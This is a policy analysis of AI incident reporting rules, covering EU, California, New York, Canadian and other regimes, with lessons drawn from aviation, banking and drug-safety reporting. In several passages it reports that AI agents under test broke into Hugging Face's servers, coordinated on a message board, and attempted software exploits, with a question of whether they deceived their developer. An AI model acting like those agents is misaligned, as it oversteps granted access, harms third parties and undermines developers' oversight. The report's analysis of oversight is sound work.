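| RAISE Act | 9 March | 12 March |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 9 March | 16 March |
| Article 73, death | 6 March, when the operator knew | 16 March |
| Code of practice, first report | 9 March | 19 March |
| SB 53, ordinary report | 9 March | 24 March |
| Code of practice, first update | 19 March, if the developer filed on the last day | 16 April |
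| Code of practice, final report | 1 May, if the developer resolves the incident then | 30 June |

The developer lost three of its ten days under Article 73 because the operator did not tell it about the incident sooner. If the agent had damaged the plant beyond repair, the two-day limit would have expired on 8 March, the day before the developer heard about the incident. A developer could argue that "where applicable" protects it in such a case, but a contract requiring customers to call the same day would be safer.

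Most of the delay in reporting the July attack on Hugging Face came before any deadline started to run. OpenAI's staff connected the attack with their own agents on 20 July. Counting from that date, the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July, California's deadline on 4 August if the attack met the state's definition, and New York's on 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it could easily have met all three. But its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers more than a week earlier, and staff had seen the first warning signs in May. Shorter deadlines would not have reduced this earlier delay. Deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of an incident also give a company with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring.

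### What the forms contain

The European Commission has written two reporting templates. It published the one for high-risk systems as a consultation draft on 26 September 2025, along with draft guidance on Article 73, which the Act had required by 2 August (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a form with five sections, of which the first three cover administrative information, the AI system and the incident.

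The Commission published the template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the code of practice, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes. Act legal lists nine items, seven of which belong in the first report:

- the start and end dates, or the best estimate of them
- the harm and who suffered it
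- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The remaining two items can follow later. One is a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any related pattern from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A developer that lacks some of the information records what is missing. Act legal points out a practical flaw in the form, which lacks a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

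The AI Office can also learn of near misses when a developer sends it an updated safety framework or an updated model report (the document in which the developer justifies releasing a model). *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) lists three places where the code uses near misses outside incident reports, including as grounds for reassessing the framework and for updating the model report. However, the developer decides whether a near miss is serious enough to undermine its earlier reasoning.

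California's form is much shorter. SB 53 requires fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services can add to these four fields, but they don't require a developer to explain the cause or describe any repair. The question about internal use is useful, and the EU's nine items have no equivalent. A "yes" would have alerted officials that the July attack came from a company's own testing rather than from a customer.

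### California's confidential summaries of internal use

SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, even if no incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing, according to the timetable quoted on Cal OES's reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

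These summaries address a gap in incident reporting by covering unreleased research models, which the EU rules may not reach. Such a model could appear in a summary months before an incident. But the agency may learn little, because it receives only the company's summary of its assessment. A summary could accurately conclude that the risk was low while leaving out the test results that an outside expert would question.

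The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the agency must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. This secrecy is sensible because the summaries may describe how to misuse a model or break into a laboratory. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies submit them on time or whether anyone in the agency has the expertise to understand them.

### What developers filed in 2026

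Hennis and Euractiv give conflicting accounts of what OpenAI filed with the AI Office. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed a serious incident report about the German-language website that the agents used as a forum. Euractiv wrote ten days later that the report concerned Hugging Face. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right, because it had its own confirmation from a Commission spokesperson about OpenAI's filings and has covered each incident separately. Regnier was probably discussing the Hugging Face report.

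According to Hennis, Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that a company must be precise about the measures it will take. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report or which article of the Act the report came under. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI, which signed the code in 2025, met the five-day limit.

The RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not formally report, shows how a reporting deadline can fail to start. Outside researchers published their evidence on 11 September, about four months after the event, and OpenAI said it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit a flaw. A company that takes this position can argue that it is not aware of a serious incident, so no deadline applies. The code's suspicion standard would make that harder to argue, but it covers deaths and infrastructure failures, not attempted intrusions.

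On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework to speed up incident reporting, as Euractiv also reported. Outsiders have so far learned more from public disclosures like this than from formal reports.

The AI Office seems to have found its information incomplete. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission would have less need to ask for the number if it had received a report of every relevant event, though the question may also cover events that the companies had no duty to report.

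California has not yet published anything about the reports it has received. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, lists a due date every January until 2038. The office must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

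Because few companies train frontier models, those restrictions could leave little in the annual report beyond a count of reported incidents, but even a count would be useful. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in 2026, so a count of zero for that year would be strong evidence that California's definition is too narrow or that developers are not reporting. The annual report does not have to cover the summaries of internal use.

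### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions

Two surveys from 2026 cover more than these laws. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and 19 countries and territories that have no frontier developer of their own. They read the original legal and policy texts, including strategies and unpassed bills, and recorded each provision separately. They recorded a "confirmed absence" where they looked for a rule and established that none existed. The data run to 30 July 2026 and exclude the United States and China.

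For incident reporting, Schwab and colleagues looked for four elements: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a time limit and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that a duty missing any of the four is unenforceable in practice. Of 105 records on the subject, 78 were confirmed absences and 27 were operative provisions, meaning they impose or recommend some kind of reporting duty. Some of the 27 are not yet in effect. Six are commitments to build reporting systems that do not work yet, and three of Brazil's four are in a bill that has been before its legislature for more than three years.

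Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

Only six of the 27 provisions set a definite time limit, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Some of those omissions are deliberate, since India has chosen to keep reports separate from penalties. Three provisions have both a time limit and a consequence: Article 73 of the AI Act, the Omnibus provision that sends some of those reports to the AI Office, and a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from generative AI.

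Nine provisions apply to the company that develops the AI, but only three, all from the EU, are binding and in force. Two of these cover high-risk systems and, because of the Omnibus, have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. The third covers general-purpose models and is backed by fines but sets no fixed time limit. Therefore, none of the twenty jurisdictions yet has a complete reporting duty that works in practice for developers.

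Several countries take reports of AI incidents through channels built for other purposes. South Korea has a general AI law with binding duties for developers, but its incident reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. India uses its cyber incident system, which requires reports within six hours. These channels already have staff and procedures, and firms know how to use them, but the reporting requirements still cover only the kinds of events they were written for. A chatbot could give thousands of people dangerous medical advice without causing a data breach, outage or suspicious transaction, so the developer might not have to report it.

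The Korean guidelines go further than EU law in one respect. Under them, a financial company should report when it is concerned that an AI incident threatening the financial system may occur, even if none has occurred. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in their sample.

The survey counts provisions, so a country that repeats a recommendation in three documents scores higher than one with a single strong statute. It does not measure whether anyone has filed a report.

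### Official records of incidents

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, came closer to testing whether reporting works. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, convened their team. Using only public evidence, the team assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, on 130 yes-or-no questions grouped into 22 indicators. It counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026 and official actions dating from January 2024 or later.

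To reach either of the top two grades for incident reporting, a country needed an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and an official record, published by authorities, of receiving, handling or reporting a specific AI incident. About a quarter of the countries, or roughly six, reached those grades. About two thirds reached them for monitoring AI risks, which governments can do without any cooperation from developers.

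Qiao and colleagues give results for the indicator as a whole, not for the question about published records, so their figure is a minimum. At least six or so countries have published a record, and others with no legal duty to report may have done so too. A published record doesn't show that a developer reported anything, because an authority that acted on a newspaper story would also qualify. Some authorities may handle reports confidentially, as California does, and would count as having no record.

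## Reports of misuse and reports from outside the developer

A developer can report only what it knows, and it may choose not to report all of that. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI had not formally reported. An AI oversight body therefore also needs reports from employees, users, victims and researchers.

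The developer may be the only one who can spot misuse by customers in advance, because the conversations are on its servers. The police may know nothing until a crime has happened.

### How developers find misuse

Large developers use automated classifiers to scan conversations for signs of prohibited uses, such as planning violence or writing malicious software. Employees review the most serious cases. They can warn the user, close the account, tell the police or later describe the case in a public threat report.

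Threat reports are voluntary and usually concern organised groups. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations. The company had detected the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. Other companies can learn what to look for from such reports, but nobody can use them to measure how common misuse is, because each developer chooses which cases to publish.

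Developers also miss a lot of misuse. A company that releases a model's weights for download cannot see what people do with the copies. Even on its own service, a company may not recognise a banned user who comes back under another account.

### The account OpenAI closed in Canada

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a local school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company's abuse detection had identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the activity did not meet its referral threshold of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

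OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. At a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack, it did not mention the shooter's account. It found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

The company then lowered its threshold so that it would refer a credible and imminent threat even if the user had not revealed a target, means and timing. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". It also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police. Solomon asked OpenAI to apply the new rules to past cases too, but Engadget could not establish whether the company had agreed (*Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*,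 2026).

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes the central allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and OpenAI's leaders overruled them. The lawsuit attributes this to insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's detection worked, and the failure was its leaders' decision not to contact the police.

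Canadian authorities still do not have the full record. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

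### What the law required, and what Canada proposes

No Canadian law obliged OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. US law lets online services give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is less clear whether that rule covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

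Laws on AI incidents would not have helped either. The harm was far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, and the EU AI Act requires a report only after harm has occurred.

Canada's proposed response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers large chatbot services. Its first-reading text would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to write guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would apply where content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent, and the June 2025 account might well have met it. However, the bill would not create a duty to notify.

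The bill does require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Each company must also publish a safety plan with its criteria for contacting the police, "if any", and the number of times it has done so. The Commission would also receive the circumstances of each police referral, which the public version of the plan must leave out.

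The plan would count referrals but not cases where a company considered a referral and decided against it, so OpenAI's decision in June 2025 would not have appeared in the figures. The Commission could fix this with regulations requiring companies to report how many accounts they closed for violence without telling the police.

Parliament may still change the bill. On 5 December, one day of public testimony remained. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech.

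### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their worst thoughts. If they expect the company to call the police, some will stop, including people who might have accepted help. OpenAI has defended a high threshold for reporting users to the police, partly by arguing that a police visit can itself be distressing. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argued that companies should be more open about their practices instead of reporting more users to the police.

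A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a killing. Its classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 harmless people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts then belong to a would-be killer. Reporting every flagged account to the police would do a great deal of harm for each attack it might prevent.

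If human reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep all the real ones, about 100 harmless people remain alongside the 90 dangerous ones. Real reviewers would do worse, because many people who write about violence never commit any, and a few who do will sound harmless. Still, OpenAI had judged the Tumbler Ridge account serious enough to close. A duty limited to such accounts would require no extra scanning, since the company has already read the messages. Under Bill C-34, companies need not search proactively for harmful content, and the Commission must take privacy into account when it writes the guidelines.

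A weakness of this reply is that if a duty begins when a company knows about a threat, the company can reduce its obligations by looking less carefully. Geist's alternative would let outsiders criticise a bad threshold before a tragedy, but publishing the threshold would not have alerted anyone to this user. Combining a narrow duty to refer with published figures on the accounts that companies did not refer would answer more of the objection than either measure alone.

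### Lessons from child protection and banking

Two older US reporting duties show what happens when private companies must pass suspicions to the state.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty on child sexual abuse material | The service knows of apparent abuse material | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | 20.5 million reports in 2024 |
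| US suspicious activity reports | A bank knows or suspects that a transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, involves crime | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury | 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023 |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (guidelines only) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | RCMP | None yet |

The child protection duty already applies to AI companies. OpenAI sent the center 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. Services must report what they find but do not have to search for it, partly because US courts could treat a government-ordered search as a search by the government, which normally needs a warrant.

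Many of these reports are hard to use. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that police could not keep up with the volume and struggled to tell which reports would lead to a child in danger. AI has added to the problem. In 2025, the center received more than a million reports connected with AI. Most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it gathered for training. Amazon did not say where the files came from, and the center said it could not act on the reports.

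Banks report transactions whenever they are in doubt, because they risk a penalty for failing to report a suspicious one but almost nothing for reporting a harmless one. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. This figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank, but it suggests that most reports don't help an investigation.

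A duty to report violent conversations would resemble the banking rule more than the child protection rule. An abuse image is usually illegal in itself, whereas a conversation about shooting people may be fiction, anger or research. If Canada turned its guidelines into a duty and fined companies only for missed referrals, the RCMP would probably receive many referrals made just to avoid a fine. Parliament could limit this by requiring a trained employee to review each case and give reasons for the referral.

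### Employees who report their own company

Employees can reveal what a developer knows but has not disclosed. For example, employees knew about the agents' message board in May, long before anyone outside the developer did.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year.

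*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state on how to design whistleblower protections. It noted that many whistleblower laws cover only violations of law, although a company can take a serious risk without breaking the law, for example by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. SB 53 partly closes this gap by covering dangers as well as violations. But its high threshold for catastrophic risk excludes most dangers, and its special protection does not extend to an engineer in another team who sees something alarming. The report also raised the question of whether to protect contractors, whom SB 53 does not mention.

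The allegations about Tumbler Ridge show how narrow the protection is. Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to report the account after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. One person planning a shooting would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, which also does not protect reports to the Canadian police or the Wall Street Journal. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegality to an authority, but it was not illegal for OpenAI to leave the account unreported.

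The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language, and the Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and can also cover people who go to the press, for example when the public faces imminent danger.

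The European protection therefore covers more people than California's, but it depends on a suspected breach of EU law. Someone who reported the escape of an unreleased research model would face the argument that the AI Act does not cover such models, although a reasonable belief that it does should be enough for protection. A bigger obstacle is that a European directive offers little help against an American employer, even though an engineer in San Francisco can use the reporting channel.

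### Users, victims and researchers

SB 53 also lets the public submit confidential reports of critical safety incidents through the Cal OES portal, on the same terms as developers. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The form asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which outsiders can rarely explain. In July, Hugging Face could have described the damage and the traces on its servers, but it could not have said whether the agents had deceived their developer, which matters under California's definition. A better form for the public would ask what happened and leave the legal classification to the office.

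Bommasani and colleagues proposed a system closer to those that collect reports of vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report adverse events, and users could choose to. The government would start with a short list of harms, review the reports regularly and expand the list as it learned more. It would send each report to the agency with the relevant expertise, such as a health regulator for a medical error. SB 53 allows for reports from both developers and users, but its narrow definition of an incident leaves out most of the harm that users experience.

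People under-report incidents, whether reporting is voluntary or required by law. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They expect reporting to work best where the reporter and the regulator both want the problem solved, or where the law protects people who report. A patient who receives bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. Voluntary reports can therefore reveal a new kind of harm, but they give a poor estimate of how often it happens.

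Researchers can find a dangerous flaw before anyone gets hurt, but developers' terms of service often prohibit the tests that reveal such flaws. A researcher who reports one may therefore lose access or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith safety research.

Software security has a routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. AI complicates this because one flaw can affect many companies. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on competitors' models too, and a model that produces abuse images may point to a problem in training data that other developers also use. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call for a system that sends each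 finding to everyone who may need to act, and suggest it could also carry reports of adverse events. Some flaws will remain after 90 days, since a developer may be able to block one harmful prompt without removing the model's ability to produce the same harmful output.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Two public databases collect incidents without relying on developers. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and its editors decide what to include. They group articles and documents about the same event under one numbered incident. The documents include OpenAI's letter to Solomon. By late 2025, the database had more than 1,200 incidents.

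The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is more automated. A machine learning model searches news reports from around the world for AI incidents and compiles information about their severity. It can process far more articles than human editors can, but it relies mostly on what journalists publish. The OECD has separately written a common framework for reporting incidents.

Both databases are useful for finding examples and noticing the same failure in several places. Neither can show how often AI causes harm, because journalists choose stories for their news value. A chatbot linked to a killing gets worldwide coverage, while a thousand wrongly refused loans may get none. News can also arrive late. A count made in August 2026 would have missed the RubyGems incident, which happened in May.

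Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of use. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled to 300 million, so reported incidents per user may have fallen even though the total rose. Neither trend shows whether unreported incidents rose or fell. Agarwal and Nene (2025) also observe in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that most jurisdictions have no standard categories for AI incidents, so two databases can count the same events differently.

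An AI oversight body could still use press-based lists to check how complete its own records are. Suppose it received 40 official reports in a year, a database listed 50 incidents of the same kind, and 10 appeared in both. The official reports would have captured 10 of the database's 50 incidents, or 20%. If they captured the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 200. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease they have missed. It assumes that appearing in one list does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Dramatic AI incidents probably attract both press coverage and official reports, so the real total would be higher than the estimate.

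## Whether a report may be used against the company that files it

A developer that reports an incident gives the authorities a dated, written account of its own failure. If a prosecutor can use that account in court, the company's lawyers will want to file late and admit as little as possible. But if nobody can use it, the company can describe a serious failure in full and face no consequences. Lawmakers have two tools for managing this conflict: a use restriction, which bars authorities from treating a report as evidence, or as grounds for enforcement, against whoever filed it, and confidentiality, which only keeps the report from the public.

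### How aviation separates reports from punishment

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

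The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can use it to report a mistake or a hazard to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, keeps no copy, and deletes other identifying details before it shares the report.

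Reporters get two separate protections, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not ask NASA for the reports, and it may not use them, or information derived from them, in enforcement. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension when four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
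- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of either, with the names attached, to the FAA and to the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

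The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight.

Those volumes don't prove that protection prompts the reports, because most now come through airlines, which forward copies from their own internal systems. In a September 2025 filing, NASA estimated that 107,100 of the 126,000 aviation reports it expected for the year would come this way.

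Better evidence comes from Denmark, where a 1997 freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Airlines complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In 2001, parliament voted unanimously for a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system. This is one country over two years, and something else may have contributed to the fall. But the fall followed disclosure, without any new penalty, so a use restriction alone might not have prevented it.

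### What happened when the FAA offered companies the same deal

AI incident reports come from companies, while NASA's come from individuals, so a second FAA scheme is a closer model. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) describes this scheme, which lets airlines and repair stations disclose their own violations without penalty.

The conditions are stricter. The company must tell the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA learns of it from another source. It must stop the violation at once, agree on a lasting fix and later audit whether the fix worked. The violation must not have been reckless or intentional, and it must not cast doubt on the company's fitness to operate. The FAA ordinarily rejects a disclosure made in connection with an accident or in anticipation of an investigation. It can use the entire contents of a rejected report as evidence.

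The scheme failed at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007, Southwest found that it had missed compulsory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The responsible FAA inspector did not ground the aircraft and encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the aircraft then made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Southwest eventually found cracks in five of the aircraft.

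The FAA had accepted earlier disclosures of similar violations without checking that Southwest had fixed the cause. A single inspector could accept and close a case. The inspector general recommended a second review, and the current rules require a senior manager to agree. But the same FAA office later accepted Southwest disclosures that did not meet the criteria, including two about accidents in 2019.

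Even well-written conditions for accepting a disclosure depend on officials who are willing to reject one from a company they deal with every week. This is a serious risk for AI oversight, because a small body that supervises a handful of developers will know them at least as well as that inspector knew Southwest.

### Under-reporting in medicine

Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a regulator. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared those reports with a more intensive count of patients' reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

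Reporting rates vary more in other counts. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which doctors reported 4%. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients.

AI developers probably fail to report for different reasons than doctors do, so the 94% under-reporting rate for adverse drug reactions shouldn't be applied to them. A doctor whose patient has a rash and takes five medicines may not know which one caused it, and has other patients waiting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier review's finding that under-reporting is strongly related to what professionals know and believe about reporting. Training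 might help with that, but restricting how reports can be used probably wouldn't, because fear of punishment is only one possible reason for not reporting. A frontier developer has complete logs and a legal department, so if it doesn't report a serious event, it has probably chosen not to.

As in medicine, a reporting channel for AI incidents can exist for years while most events go unreported. Drug manufacturers are a closer comparison to AI developers than doctors are. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. An AI developer could similarly report an escape on time but call it a configuration error. Restricting the use of reports against the companies that file them removes one motive for doing this, the fear of creating evidence, but companies may still fear losing customers.

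### How much protection AI rules give

AI laws and bills range from almost no protection to more than aviation gives.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Can authorities use it against the company or person who filed it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office | Yes, although a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
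| FAA company scheme | FAA | Not if the FAA accepts it; yes if the FAA rejects it |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | No, except for crimes and accidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | Secretary of Commerce | No, with three exceptions |

California keeps incident reports from the public, apart from anonymised annual summaries, but SB 53 does not restrict how the reports can be used. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to other state agencies, and the law's reporting provisions do not stop the attorney general from relying on it when seeking penalties.

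In the EU, signatories to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal attributes the same position to the Commission and compares it with EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a sanction. The firm adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. It gives companies little protection in any case, because a report can show when staff first knew of a problem even if the company admits nothing, and the AI Office both receives the reports and proposes the fines. The code also refers to the AI Act's confidentiality rules, which limit who else can read a report but not what the Office does with it.

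India wants its national AI incident database to collect reports without penalising those who file them. A company there would have little to fear whether or not it reported an incident.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, gives developers the most protection. No court or agency could use a report against the developer that filed it, or use material that the developer created solely to prepare it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes three exceptions. Agencies could use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty itself. A developer could also still be held liable based on information "obtained independently of the report".

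The word "independently" will be hard to apply. Suppose the Secretary shares a report with the Federal Trade Commission, which then demands the server logs that the report mentions. The logs existed before the report, but the commission learned about them from it. The bill does not settle whether such evidence is independent or who has to prove it. The exception for emergencies is also unclear, because an order to suspend a dangerous model both prevents a risk and regulates the developer.

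The bill also lacks the limits that the FAA places on its own schemes, so it would protect a developer that had been reckless, had hurt people or had not fixed the problem. It would protect only the company, whereas NASA's system primarily protects the individual. An engineer whose error appears in the report could still face a lawsuit based on it.

In its lawsuit over the July attack, California relies partly on OpenAI's own account of events. Under the bill, a state could not use a company's confidential report to the Secretary, but it could probably still use the company's public statements as independent information. As a side effect, lawyers would advise developers to say very little publicly, even while reporting everything to the Secretary.

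The bill could also weaken California's law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting law as a substitute if that law is at least substantially equivalent, even if no report goes to the state. If the office accepted this bill, California would lose reports that its attorney general can use, and no state could use the federal reports that replaced them.

### A company's decision to report

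A simple model with invented figures shows when protection changes whether a company reports. A developer discovers a failure that nobody outside the company knows about. Filing a report costs $5 million in staff time and follow-up work. Fines and lawsuits cost a further amount, L, if the authorities can prove what happened. If the developer stays silent, the authorities find out anyway with probability p, and the developer then pays L plus a penalty, S, for its silence.

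If a report can be used against the company that files it, reporting costs the company 5 + L million dollars, where L is its liability for the incident, because the report supplies the proof. Staying silent costs p × (L + S) million on average, where p is the chance that the incident is found out anyway and S is the penalty for not reporting it. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if S is greater than (5 + (1 − p) × L) / p.

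If the use restriction has no loopholes, the authorities still have to find their own proof, so reporting costs 5 + p × L. The expected liability is now the same whether or not the company reports, so reporting is cheaper whenever S is greater than 5 / p, however serious the failure was.

| Chance that the authorities find out anyway | Penalty needed without protection, L = $20 million | Penalty needed without protection, L = $200 million | Penalty needed with a watertight restriction |
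|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $230 million | $1,850 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $210 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $8 million | $28 million | $6 million |

The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. At a 10% chance of discovery, the maximum penalty would reach $50 million after 25 days. It would reach $1,850 million after about two and a half years.

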